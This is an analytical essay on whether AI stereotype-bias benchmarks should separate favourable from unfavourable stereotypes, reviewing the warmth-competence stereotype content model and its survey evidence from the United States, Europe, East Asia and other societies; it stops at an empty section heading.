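# Positive and negative stereotypes as linked pairs, and whether bias benchmarks should separate them

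## What positive and negative stereotypes are, and the choice facing benchmark builders

A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a social group, such as the belief that Germans are scientific-minded or that Turks are cruel. In 1933 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly asked Princeton students to tick the traits that fitted ten racial and ethnic groups, and 78% ticked "scientific-minded" for Germans and 54% ticked "cruel" for Turks. For decades afterwards, researchers who wanted to explain discrimination looked mostly for unflattering traits, and some came to regard stereotypes as derogatory by nature. Schneider (2004) recounts this history in *The Psychology of Stereotyping* but does not make negative content part of the definition. Favourable and unfavourable generalisations may well differ in their consequences, but Schneider sees no prior reason to think that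 they differ in kind.

Researchers who test AI systems for stereotyping usually split a stereotype into an identity term, which names the group, and an attribute, which is the trait ascribed to it. Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, collected stereotypes in this format from students across India, and gave the students "South Indians are intelligent" and "Jains are vegetarian" as examples. As benchmark entries, these become (South Indians, intelligent), which is favourable, and (Jains, vegetarian), which is neutral. Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, gathered stereotypes by telephone in four African countries, including an unfavourable one, (police, corrupt). The three entries differ in valence, which is whether the attribute taken by itself is favourable, neutral or unfavourable.

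### How a benchmark tests a model

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict and produce more, and in the process it picks up associations between groups and traits. A stereotype benchmark is a fixed set of test items for measuring those associations. Its builder collects pairs of group and attribute from the social science literature, surveys, paid annotators or a language model, and turns each pair into sentences or questions. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023), for example, turns (Italian, seductive) into "A seductive person bought a coat" and "An Italian person bought a coat". The model is asked whether the second sentence follows from the first. It does not, so every "yes" counts as a stereotypical inference, and the score is the share of such answers. Verma and colleagues tested six commercial models this way. On the Kenyan stereotypes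 in English, the rate ranged from 19.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 36.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Other builders use multiple-choice questions. One item in *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a book club with two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and asks which of them was forgetful. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that one cannot know, and the benchmark records how often a model picks the 78-year-old instead. The strongest models now rarely make this mistake. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. It had models write stories instead, and counted which social characteristics appeared together more often than expected by chance.

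Another method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same statement about two groups. This method can give contradictory results, as *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) shows with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model assigned a higher probability to both "good at math" and "bad at math" after "Girls" than after "Boys". Depending on the model and the language, 17–30% of the stereotypes tested produced this kind of contradiction.

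The remedy is to test the opposite attribute as well, so even a benchmark made up only of unfavourable stereotypes needs some favourable words as a check. Parrish and colleagues, for example, also ask who was *not* forgetful. *IndoBias* (2026), a benchmark for Indonesian languages, lists a positive and a negative pole for each trait, such as "hard worker" and "lazy". These are opposites on one scale, and someone who believes one of a group need not believe the other. Psychologists' linked pairs are instead two distinct traits, such as clever and cold, that the same people ascribe to the same group at the same time.

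### What to do with the favourable ones

Anyone who collects stereotypes without filtering them will find praise among them, and has to decide what to do with it.

One option is to leave positive stereotypes out. Parrish and colleagues did this in effect, since each of their question templates relies on a source that reports the bias as negative or harmful. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses a common intuition behind this choice. It acknowledges that positive words can be stereotypical, but says they would generally do less damage to society. The drawback is that a model could call every Asian person a gifted mathematician and the benchmark would not detect it.

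A builder can also keep the favourable stereotypes as a separate set. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, collected 500 English posts containing positive gender stereotypes and 500 containing negative ones, and scored the two sets separately. Sun's reason was that favourable generalisations can still essentialise a group, that is, treat a trait as part of its members' nature. People who object to separating the two kinds often have in mind dismissing one of them, which is a different decision.

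A builder can also mix positive and negative stereotypes without labeling them. *StereoSet* (2020) counts "Asians are good at math" as a stereotype in the same way it counts an insult. Its builders used an automatic classifier to sort the sentences by sentiment, but only afterwards, to describe what they had collected. A single score from such a mixture cannot distinguish a model that favors flattering stereotypes from one that favors insulting ones. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) cites an earlier critique by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, who objected that StereoSet and similar benchmarks weight all tests equally "regardless of their potential harm".

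The remaining option is to keep every stereotype and rate each one. Jha and colleagues did so on a scale of offensiveness, and *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) extended the approach to 20 languages. Its rationale is that all stereotypes can have negative effects, but those that imply degeneracy or criminality are especially offensive. Makovska and colleagues did the same for 120 claims about Ukrainian veterans and internally displaced people. They kept the "seemingly positive" claims, such as idealised expectations of veterans, and had people rate the severity of each claim. Users of a rated benchmark can choose their own cut-off or report results for each level. The meaning of those results depends on what the raters were asked to judge, such as offensiveness or severity.

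### Valence, offensiveness and harm

These three are easy to confuse, and the literature does not always separate them. For example, Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) treat offensiveness as part of valence in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, though they insist that the impact of a pairing is separate.

A stereotype's valence depends only on the attribute, and people disagree about whether a given attribute is good or bad. Schneider imagines university students and oil-rig workers who all believe that gay men are kind. The students mean it as a compliment, but the rig workers think that kind men are not real men, so for them the belief is unfavourable.

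Offensiveness depends on how people would take a remark, so even a string of compliments can be offensive. *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* (2024) examined automatically generated replies to sexist generalisations. Most participants were offended by a reply that called women strong, resilient, intelligent and able to handle their emotions "without shedding a tear". Another reply, which praised women's intelligence and intuition, offended none of them.

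The harm an attribute does depends on the group it is applied to. Davani and colleagues observe that "bossy" is slightly offensive in general but can be highly offensive when said of women, because it bears on their conduct and competence at work. They make a similar point about "women are polite". The sentiment is pleasant, but the belief comes from a history of expecting women to serve others, and it could skew a system that recommends jobs.

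Wealth shows how far the answers can diverge. "Rich" is a favourable attribute on most people's reckoning, and the annotators whom Jha and colleagues employed all judged it inoffensive as a generalisation about a group. Yet when Le Jeune and colleagues asked people in Britain about particular pairings, the link between high income and being Jewish came out as harmful. Neither panel made a mistake. The questions were different, as they are across the rated benchmarks generally:

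| Benchmark builders | What the raters judge | What they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | An attribute without a particular group | How offensive it would be as a generalisation about a group |
| Verma and colleagues | A whole stereotype that the rater supplied | How offensive it is |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | A pairing found in stories by AI models | Whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype |
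| Makovska and colleagues | A claim about veterans or displaced people | How serious the consequences would be if many people believed it |

A "benign" stereotype, then, is benign only relative to one of these questions.

### The argument against separation

The case for keeping favourable and unfavourable stereotypes together starts from the stereotype content model, a theory that the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002 based on American surveys. According to the theory, people judge a group on warmth, meaning whether it has good intentions, and on competence, meaning whether it can act on them. Groups seen as having higher status tend to seem more competent, while groups seen as competitors tend to seem colder. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) points out that the theory does not treat a stereotype as a positive or negative view of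 a group. A group can score high on one dimension and low on the other, which psychologists call a mixed stereotype.

Jha and colleagues brought a version of this idea into benchmark design, in the limitations section of their paper. (Asians, hardworking) is not offensive by itself, they write, but it becomes a problem once people rank Asians against other groups, and it "exists in tandem" with (Asians, socially awkward), which is offensive. Spelled out and made general, the argument runs like this:

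1. Many groups have a mixed stereotype: people praise them on warmth or competence and disparage them on the other.
2. So positive stereotypes of a group rarely occur without negative ones. (This is the linked-pair claim.)
3. A stereotype that rarely occurs without a negative partner is not harmless, however inoffensive its attribute may be.
4. A benchmark that sets favourable stereotypes apart as harmless treats them as if they stood alone.
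5. Attributes nevertheless differ in how offensive they are, and users of a benchmark need to know by how much.
6. Therefore a benchmark should not set favourable stereotypes apart as harmless. It should keep all stereotypes and label how offensive each attribute is.

Step 3's denial that positive stereotypes are harmless can also be supported without steps 1 and 2, because praise may do harm on its own. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, write that some stereotypes look positive on the surface but still have negative consequences. Schneider suggests that Asian Americans may resent being called smart because the compliment leaves no room for variety among them. Makovska and colleagues cite research in which portraying veterans as heroes led people to steer them towards a narrow set of lower-paying jobs. None of these harms requires an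 unfavourable stereotype to accompany the favourable one, so evidence that praise does harm is not yet evidence for the linked-pair claim.

### Three readings of the linked-pair claim

The claim that positive stereotypes rarely occur without negative ones can mean at least three things, and a study that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

On the co-occurrence reading, the claim is only that groups with favourable stereotypes also have unfavourable ones. Ukrainian veterans are an example. In a 2024 survey that Makovska and colleagues cite, 76% of Ukrainians believed that society respects veterans, and 86% expected veterans to suffer psychological and emotional instability. To support the claim in general, a researcher would collect people's beliefs about many groups and count the groups with both kinds.

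The count needs a baseline, though, because a group can easily have both positive and negative stereotypes by chance. Suppose people attach ten attributes to every group, and a coin toss decides whether each one is favourable or unfavourable. The chance that all ten fall the same way is 2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 512, so about 99.8% of groups would have both kinds. Convincing evidence would have to show more mixed images than chance produces, or show the pattern that the stereotype content model predicts, with praise on one dimension and disparagement on the other.

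The trade-off reading is that, across the whole set of groups, those that people rate higher on competence tend to get lower ratings for warmth. The evidence for it is a negative correlation between the two ratings. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) applies this measure to AI models, correlating warmth and competence scores for 34 regional identities.

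Many groups can have mixed stereotypes without a trade-off between warmth and competence, and vice versa. If groups are spread evenly over the four combinations of high and low scores, half of them have mixed stereotypes, but the correlation between the two dimensions is zero. If every group scores above the midpoint on both dimensions, no group is disparaged, but the correlation can still be strongly negative because the groups rated most competent are rated slightly less warm than the rest.

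Listeners may infer a negative stereotype from a positive one. Schneider remarks that calling someone smart may be an indirect way of saying that the person is not sociable or athletic. If so, a speaker can convey the unfavourable half of a stereotype without stating it. Surveys of existing beliefs cannot establish whether listeners make this inference, however many groups they cover. Testing it requires an experiment that randomly assigns some people to hear that a group is clever and others to hear something neutral or nothing, then asks everyone to rate the group's warmth. The group should be unfamiliar or invented, because listeners who give a familiar group a low rating may simply be remembering a stereotype they already knew.

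The choice of reading matters most at step 3. If favourable and unfavourable stereotypes only co-occur, a favourable entry in a benchmark is a sign that unfavourable entries about the same group probably exist, and the builder could make sure to collect them. If the link is a trade-off, the builder would know which dimension to search. The favourable sentence would itself convey the unfavourable belief only if the link is inference, in which case a model that produced nothing but the compliment would still have conveyed that belief.

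## The 2002 American surveys behind the stereotype content model

The evidence that many groups have a mixed stereotype goes back to *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), in which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues asked nine samples of Americans how society sees groups ranging from rich people to welfare recipients. At the time, psychologists mostly followed Gordon Allport, who in 1954 had described prejudice as antipathy, a uniform dislike of a group. On that view, people describe their own group favorably, and if they praise another group, they are probably trying to be fair. Fiske and colleagues suspected that much prejudice instead combines respect with dislike, or affection with disrespect.

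### Two causes and four combinations

According to the theory, people infer a group's warmth and competence from its position in society. Perceived status should predict competence, because people tend to assume that those with prestigious jobs and money have earned them. Resentful observers might instead have decided that high-status groups inherited their position or cheated. Perceived competition should predict low warmth, because a group whose gains seem to come at other people's expense looks ill-intentioned. Competition here includes more than rivalry for good jobs, so welfare recipients count as competitors because many people see them as a drain on everyone else's resources.

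Each combination of high and low scores should attract its own emotion:

| Image | Perceived position | Emotion | Expected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | High status, not competing | Admiration | One's own group, close allies |
| Warm, not competent | Low status, not competing | Pity | Elderly people, disabled people, housewives |
| Competent, not warm | High status, competing | Envy | Asians, Jews, rich people, feminists |
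| Neither | Low status, competing | Contempt | Welfare recipients, poor people |

The emotions depend on whom people hold responsible. People pity those whose misfortune seems beyond their control and feel contempt for those they blame for their own misfortune. They envy those who have something they lack and who seem to have got it by their own ability.

### How the surveys worked

In preliminary work, the researchers had picked the groups themselves, so they could be accused of choosing ones that fitted the theory. Before Study 1, they therefore asked 31 people in Massachusetts to list the types of people that society sorts into groups. Black people came up most often (74%), followed by Hispanics and rich people (45% each). The researchers still chose some of the final 23 groups themselves. They included housewives, whom only 3% had named, and feminists, whom nobody had named, and both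 groups turned out to have mixed stereotypes.

In Study 1, 73 students and 38 other adults, mostly the students' friends and relatives, rated every group from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The competence items were competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent. The warmth items were tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere. For status, respondents judged a group's jobs, economic success and education. For competition, they judged items such as whether resources that go to the group are taken away from "people like me". The instructions were to report how American society views each group and to leave personal beliefs aside, partly to discourage merely polite answers.

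Study 2 was the stricter test. The researchers ran a new listing exercise that explicitly asked participants for low-status groups and groups they belonged to, the two kinds most likely to have uniform rather than mixed stereotypes. They kept the 25 groups that enough participants named, and 148 students each rated about half of them. The researchers also removed overlaps between the scales. They dropped "competitive" and "independent" from the competence scale, and they dropped education from the status scale because it was too close to "intelligent".

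In Study 3, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to five more samples, ranging from 125 students in Colorado to 19 residents of a Chicago retirement home. The questionnaire covered only six groups, which they had selected partly because earlier respondents placed them far from the middle and agreed about them. The results can therefore show that other Americans recognise the clear cases, but not how common such cases are.

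### Clusters, emotions and correlations

The ratings, averaged across respondents, place each group at a point on a plane with competence on one axis and warmth on the other. Fiske and colleagues used cluster analysis to find out whether the points form clumps. A first procedure merges the nearest points step by step, and the analyst stops just before a merger would join clearly dissimilar clusters. A second procedure then assigns each group to one of the remaining clusters.

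Both samples in Study 1 produced four clusters. Study 2, which added the respondents' own groups, produced five. Study 4 then asked 55 students, 50 of them women, which emotions the same groups arouse, again as society sees it. The averages for the five clusters, all on the five-point scale, were:

| Groups | Competence | Warmth | Admiration | Pity | Envy | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
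| Christians, middle-class people, students, White people, women | 3.78 | 3.79 | 2.72 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| Asians, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 | 2.82 | 1.37 | 2.58 | 1.76 |
| Disabled, elderly and intellectually disabled people | 2.28 | 3.73 | 2.29 | 3.66 | 1.03 | 1.70 |
| Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | 1.36 | 3.39 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
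| Black people, blue-collar workers, gay men, Hispanics, Muslims, Native Americans, young people | 3.16 | 3.14 | 2.06 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 1.82 |

The emotions respondents reported mostly matched the theory's predictions. The main surprise was that poor people attracted more pity than contempt. The envied groups also received slightly more admiration than the respondents' own groups did, which the researchers had partly expected, as a grudging acknowledgement of success.

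The data supported one of the two causal hypotheses better than the other. The correlations in the table below are between the groups' average ratings, and the last two columns give counts of mixed images by two different methods.

| Sample | Groups | Status with competence | Competition with warmth | In a mixed cluster | Warmth and competence differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, students | 23 | 0.98 | −0.68 | 13 | 20 |
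| Study 1, other adults | 23 | 0.97 | −0.53 | 11 | 17 |
| Study 2 | 24 | 0.98 | −0.64 | 9 | 19 |
| Study 3, five samples | 6 | 0.97 | −0.69 | 5 | 6 |

The correlation of 0.98 between status and competence is high enough to suggest that the two sets of questions measure the same thing. Fiske and colleagues reply that a good job is not a trait, and the correlation did not fall when they removed the overlapping items. Averaging over many respondents also hides disagreement among them. Within individual respondents, the correlation between status and competence averaged between 0.64 and 0.88, which is still strong. The correlation between competition and warmth weakened to between −0.11 and −0.36, and in Study 1 about a quarter of respondents did not show it.

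Correlations also don't show the direction of cause, since people might infer a group's status from its supposed talents. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) describes an experiment that addresses this problem. Students read about an unfamiliar ethnic group that was supposedly about to immigrate to the United States. When the text described the group as having prestigious jobs, the students expected people to see it as more competent, but no less warm. When the text described the group as taking power and resources from others, they expected people to see it as colder, but no less competent. Status and competition therefore seem to have separate effects, status on perceived competence and competition on perceived warmth.

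### What counts as mixed

In one of their tests for mixed stereotypes, Fiske and colleagues check only whether respondents' warmth and competence ratings of the same group differ by more than sampling error would explain. The group does not have to score high on one and low on the other.

Very small differences pass, such as the 0.19 points by which students in Study 1 rated Arabs higher on competence than on warmth. In Study 2, White people passed because they scored 0.48 points higher on competence, and Christians because they scored 0.33 points higher on warmth, although both groups belong to the cluster that is high on both dimensions. Homeless people also passed, although they belong to the cluster that is low on both.

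Cuddy and colleagues use the loose test when they report that, on average, 83% of the groups in the American samples scored significantly higher on one dimension than the other. They conclude that most groups have ambivalent stereotypes. The highest figure in their range is 100%, from Study 3, and it includes welfare recipients, the only group in that study that the 2002 paper describes as fitting pure derogation.

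Cuddy and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling a cluster mixed. Its average warmth and competence scores must differ, its high score must exceed that of the clusters low on that dimension, and its low score must fall below that of the clusters high on that dimension. The better numbers to cite are the counts of groups in mixed clusters, which are about half of the list in Study 1 and 9 of 24 in Study 2.

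Even so, "low" means low compared with other groups. The competent-but-cold cluster in Study 2 averaged 3.23 for warmth, which is above the midpoint of the scale and slightly above the 3.14 of the middle cluster, which is not labelled cold. Some envied groups did fall below the midpoint for warmth in Study 3, with rich people at 2.48 and feminists at 2.75, but Black professionals scored 3.37. Disparagement is clearer in the competence ratings of the pitied groups, which averaged 2.28 in Study 2.

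Another reason not to read these scores as insults is that the final scales contain only favourable adjectives, because respondents in the preliminary work had not used the unfavourable ones consistently. A low warmth score therefore means respondents thought society does not call a group warm, but not necessarily that society calls it hostile. Fiske and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that much prejudice consists of withholding praise. That seems right, but a benchmark records attributes that people do ascribe to groups, and (Asians, socially awkward) is a stronger statement than the absence of praise.

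Wolf, von Hecker and Maio (2017), in *Affective and Cognitive Orientations in Intergroup Perception*, asked Americans how well both favourable and unfavourable traits fitted a typical member of each group, and subtracted the unfavourable ratings from the favourable ones. A score below zero would mean real disparagement. Of six groups that the model classes as mixed, only rich people fell below zero on their weak dimension, with −0.47 for warmth. Asians scored 0.17 for warmth, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Germans 0.25. Elderly people scored 0.31 for competence, housewives 0.67 and South Americans 0.83. As the model predicts, one dimension was clearly higher than the other, but for most of these groups the difference was between strongly and mildly favourable ratings.

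These respondents gave their own opinions, and may have been more polite than if they had been describing society's. Still, "mixed" in this literature often means "better on one dimension than on the other", and the argument about benchmarks works only if it means "good on one and bad on the other".

### How many mixed groups chance would produce

If warmth and competence are independent and each is high for half of all groups, a quarter of the groups will fall into each of the four combinations. Two of these combinations are mixed, meaning high on one trait and low on the other, so half of all groups would have a mixed stereotype by chance alone.

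By that standard, chance alone would make 12 of the 24 groups in Study 2 mixed, and 9 were. This comparison is slightly biased against the theory because the calculation has no middle cluster. Without the seven groups in the middle, 9 of the remaining 17 were mixed, where chance would give 8.5. The results of Study 1 look better for the theory. Of the 17 groups outside the middle, 13 were mixed in the students' ratings and 11 in the other adults' ratings. But the list of groups in Study 1 was not designed to include the respondents' own groups, so few groups on it were likely to be rated high on both warmth and competence, and none were.

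The 2002 paper does not report the correlation between warmth and competence, which would be negative if there were a trade-off, but it can be estimated in two ways. The first uses perceived status in place of competence, because the two are closely correlated. Status had a correlation with warmth of 0.04 and −0.09 in the two samples of Study 1 and 0.35 in Study 2. The second gives every group the average scores of its cluster and calculates the correlation from those, which yields about −0.07, −0.11 and 0.38. The researchers had excluded drug dealers from Study 2 as an outlier because their warmth score was far below every other group's. Including them raises the 0.38 estimate to about 0.44, because they also scored low on competence.

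Once the list includes people's own groups and the groups they despise, the groups that seem more competent also seem, if anything, somewhat warmer, so these results don't look like a trade-off between warmth and competence.

This is consistent with the theory, which gives each dimension its own cause. It would predict a trade-off only where high-status groups are also the ones people see as competitors. Later summaries nonetheless make a stronger claim. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick write in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007) that warmth and competence "often correlate negatively" when people judge groups. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* reports correlations from −0.19 to 0.92 across samples from many countries, so clearly negative values are at best uncommon.

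### Why praise can coexist with prejudice

The 2002 paper also argues that praise for a group on one dimension is not evidence against prejudice, and often helps keep the group in its existing social position. This argument does not depend on how many groups have mixed stereotypes.

When people see a group as warm but not competent, its perceived incompetence justifies keeping its members from being in charge. Praise for their warmth rewards them for going along with this, since the praised traits, such as being good-natured, also suit a subordinate. Fiske and colleagues mention the advice that women should not seem too clever. When people see a group as competent but cold, its perceived competence explains its success and so supports the belief that society rewards merit, while its perceived coldness makes it seem acceptable to resent or exclude its members. Fiske and colleagues write that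 someone who agrees that Jews are extraordinarily clever is at least as likely to be dangerously antisemitic as not, because conspiracy theories about Jews depend on the idea that they are clever.

Warmth and competence are separate dimensions, so a person can think of the old as "nice but dotty" without feeling torn. Envy and pity even require both a positive and a negative stereotype. Nobody envies a group with no desirable qualities, and people do not usually pity a group they consider superior to their own.

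This account persuasively explains how the two halves can fit together, and it is enough to refute the idea that a compliment proves goodwill. But its claim about what mixed stereotypes do goes beyond the surveys, which did not test whether people who hold such stereotypes are more willing to accept inequality, or whether hearing the praise makes them more willing. The best support in Cuddy and colleagues is that people who believe the world is just connect status with competence more strongly than others do. That fits the idea of justification, but it concerns only competence, one of the two dimensions.

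The emotion ratings can also be read in more than one way. Envy and admiration did go together, as the argument requires. But both kinds of mixed group attracted much less contempt (1.76 and 1.70) than the groups low on both dimensions (2.50), so someone could equally conclude that a little praise protects a group. Cuddy and colleagues would answer that envy is the more volatile emotion. They argue that people may shop at an envied minority's stores in ordinary times and loot them when order breaks down, citing the Chinese in Indonesia and Koreans in Los Angeles. A survey of students in calm conditions could not detect that danger or rule it out.

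Respondents reported what they thought society believes. If half the country respected a group and the other half disliked it, respondents might well describe the group as competent and cold, even though few individuals held both beliefs. The benchmark argument assumes that the same person holds both beliefs in a linked pair.

### Groups with uniformly good or bad images

Study 2 found five groups with a good image on both dimensions: Christians, middle-class people, students, White people and women. These groups count against the linked-pair claim. Nine other groups were high on one dimension and low on the other, so five of the 14 groups with a favourable image on at least one dimension (36%) had no matching weakness. If the two dimensions were independent, the share would be one in three. Neither figure fits the claim that favourable stereotypes "rarely" occur alone.

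Fiske and colleagues expected this cluster, which they attribute to people thinking well of their own groups and of those that set the standard for society. That suggests a narrower claim, that favourable stereotypes of *outsiders* rarely come without unfavourable ones. The surveys fit this claim better, since no clear outsider group scored high on both warmth and competence. But it is not always clear who counts as an outsider. Women were in the all-good cluster, while men were grouped with rich people as competent but cold. Three-quarters of the respondents in that study were women, which may partly explain women's placement, although ratings differed by the respondents' gender or ethnicity in only 8% of the researchers' comparisons.

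A group can also have a good average on both dimensions and still be subject to particular insults. The questionnaire had no items on whether society thinks of women as bossy or emotional, and a benchmark that collects attributes one by one would certainly include such entries. The all-good cluster is therefore evidence against a general pairing of praise on one dimension with disparagement on the other, but it does not show that any group escapes unfavourable stereotypes altogether.

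Homeless people, poor people and welfare recipients scored low on both warmth and competence, and the 2007 review by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick adds drug addicts and undocumented migrants. These groups do not contradict the linked-pair claim, which does not cover disparagement without praise. But they show that the claim is limited as a guide to collecting data, because a benchmark builder who started from compliments to find hidden insults would miss the people who attract the most contempt.

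Which groups fall in this cluster can depend on the respondents and the questions. *Lay representations of social class* summarises later work in which people often see the poor as warmer but less competent than others. In *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*, respondents rated poor people close to the middle of the scale for competence and clearly above it for warmth. The study counts this as an ambivalent stereotype, although neither score was low.

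The remaining seven groups, in the middle of the plane, may have no settled stereotype, or they may have several that cancel out. Black people are the best-documented case. As a single category they landed in the middle, but when Study 1 asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people, respondents rated the first as competent but not warm and the second as low on both. Fiske and colleagues suspect that gay men and Muslims divide in a similar way. The researchers found no sign that respondents disagreed more about the middle groups than about the others, and could not settle which explanation was right.

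## Tests of the model in other countries

All respondents in the 2002 surveys were American, so mixed stereotypes might have been specific to the United States. People who have learned to avoid open prejudice may balance an insult with a compliment, and a country with unusually many ethnic and religious groups may need finer distinctions than friend and enemy. Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues (*Stereotype content model across cultures*, 2009) raised these doubts about their own theory and tested it on 1,028 people in seven European and three East Asian societies.

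Cuddy and colleagues describe the model's general rules as potentially universal: the two dimensions, the many mixed images, and the roles of status and competition. Two countries can follow these rules and still disagree about almost every group. For example, 40 Belgian students who rated the groups from the American surveys thought welfare recipients warm but not very competent, whereas Americans had rated them low on both. Cuddy and colleagues explain that Belgians saw welfare recipients as less exploitative, so the same rule gave a different result.

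### European and East Asian surveys

In the main European study, 755 people, mostly students, rated the 15 countries that then belonged to the European Union. Because the study included every member country, the researchers could not pick groups that suited the theory. Respondents reported how citizens of the European Community in general saw each country, and the averages below exclude respondents' ratings of their own country.

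| Countries | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, United Kingdom | 4.01 | 2.73 |
| Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | 3.49 | 3.10 |
| Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Spain | 3.13 | 3.53 |

Cuddy and colleagues count all three clusters as mixed, so every country on the list had a mixed image. Thirteen of the 15 countries passed the looser test of a significant difference. As in the American data, "low" often means "lower than the others", since only the cluster of Germany and the United Kingdom averaged below the scale's midpoint of 3 on either dimension.

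Still, the two columns move in opposite directions, the trade-off that was missing from the American surveys. Repeated reminders in the instructions that all 15 countries belonged to one community may have helped produce it. The researchers suspect that these reminders discouraged respondents from treating any country as wholly good or wholly bad, and a list without groups at those two extremes is likely to show a trade-off.

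In Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, 233 students rated groups that other students in the same society had named. The share of groups that passed the looser test was 59% in Hong Kong, 78% in South Korea and 86% in Japan. Hong Kong had clearly mixed clusters, with one averaging 4.28 for competence and 2.65 for warmth, and another averaging 2.52 and 3.65. South Korea's supposedly warm but incompetent cluster averaged 2.98 for competence and 3.20 for warmth. That difference was not significant, so the cluster fails the researchers' own standard.

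The clearest difference from the West was that none of the three East Asian samples had a cluster that was high on both warmth and competence. Japanese students rated their own university as more competent than warm, and their family and friends as more warm than competent. East Asian students rated students only 0.02 to 0.18 points above the average of the other groups on warmth and competence combined. The gap was 0.44 in Belgium, and 0.29 and 0.49 in two American samples. Cuddy and colleagues attribute this to norms of modesty.

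In the American data, the groups with an all-good image were the main evidence against the linked-pair claim, so their absence here gives that claim some support. But cluster counts can vary between analyses of the same ratings. Fiske, Cuddy and a partly different team reanalysed the Japanese ratings for a later study and placed every group in a mixed cluster, although the 2009 analysis had found two clusters that were low on both dimensions.

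### Income inequality

*Nations' income inequality predicts ambivalence in stereotype content* (Durante, Fiske and colleagues, 2013) covers 37 samples from 25 societies, with 3,229 respondents. In each sample, the researchers averaged the warmth and competence ratings of every group and correlated the two sets of averages. A strong positive correlation means that the groups lie along a line from low on both traits to high on both. A correlation near zero means that the groups are spread across all combinations of the two traits, including high warmth with low competence and low warmth with high competence. Durante and colleagues therefore use a correlation near zero, rather than a negative one, as their sign of ambivalence.

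They compared these correlations with each country's Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one household has everything). Ten of the samples show the range:

| Sample | Gini coefficient | Correlation of warmth with competence |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 48.2 | −0.19 |
| South Korea | 31.4 | −0.07 |
| United States, students | 45.0 | −0.03 |
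| Israel, Jews | 39.2 | 0.08 |
| South Africa | 65.0 | 0.11 |
| Switzerland, German-speaking students | 33.7 | 0.28 |
| Belgium | 28.0 | 0.48 |
| Switzerland, French-speaking non-students | 33.7 | 0.80 |
| Israel, Arabs | 39.2 | 0.81 |
| Northern Ireland, Protestants | 34.0 | 0.91 |

The average correlation between perceived warmth and competence was 0.40. Twenty-one of the correlations were significantly positive, and six were negative, none of them significantly. In most of these places, people tend to think that the groups they see as competent are also warm. This is strong evidence against the trade-off reading as a general rule about the groups within a society.

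Countries with more unequal incomes tend to have a lower correlation between warmth and competence, though the relationship is only moderate (r = −0.34). Durante and colleagues suggest that mixed stereotypes console people. If the poor are seen as kind and the rich as cold, each group seems to have some advantage, and the gap between rich and poor is easier to accept. The relationship stayed about the same size when the researchers controlled for average income or for how far a society accepts unequal power, but with the income control it narrowly missed statistical significance.

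An r of −0.34 means that inequality accounts for about 12% of the variation between samples. However, Bolivia and Switzerland each supplied four samples, which are not independent tests of a national statistic. Averaging the samples within each society leaves 25 data points and a correlation of about −0.35, which is just as large but no longer statistically significant. Later data support the result, as KNOMAD's *Stereotyping Immigrants Inequality & Conflict* (2017), a set of presentation slides, gives −0.33 for 43 samples. None of this shows that inequality causes mixed stereotypes, and five of the six lowest correlations come from the Americas, where another factor may be responsible.

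Mixed images still occur where the correlation is high. In the samples with a weak correlation, an average of 61% of groups fell into mixed clusters, compared with 45% in the others and the 50% expected by chance. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* repeats the usual summary of the model, that most groups have a mixed image. In the data of Durante and colleagues, most groups had one in 20 of 37 samples, plus Japan, where every group did.

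Part of what looks like a national difference may also come from which groups people were asked to rate. When a Portuguese sample rated groups within Portugal, none of those groups fell into a mixed cluster. In the European study, Portuguese students had rated 13 nations significantly higher on one dimension than on the other. The two tests differ in strictness, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

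The societies differed mainly in how many groups people saw as warm but incompetent. The share of these groups fell as the correlation rose (r = −0.48), while the share of competent but cold groups was almost unrelated to it (r = 0.09). The competent but cold stereotype therefore seems to be the more stable of the two across societies.

The theory names two causes of stereotypes, status and competition, and status was the far better predictor. It predicted competence stereotypes in every sample with the necessary data, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.99. Competition significantly predicted coldness in only 15 of 36 samples, and among Israeli Arabs the relationship was reversed. A benchmark builder who knows a group's status can make a fair guess at its competence stereotype, but would need local evidence to guess whether people think the group is cold.

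### Peace and conflict

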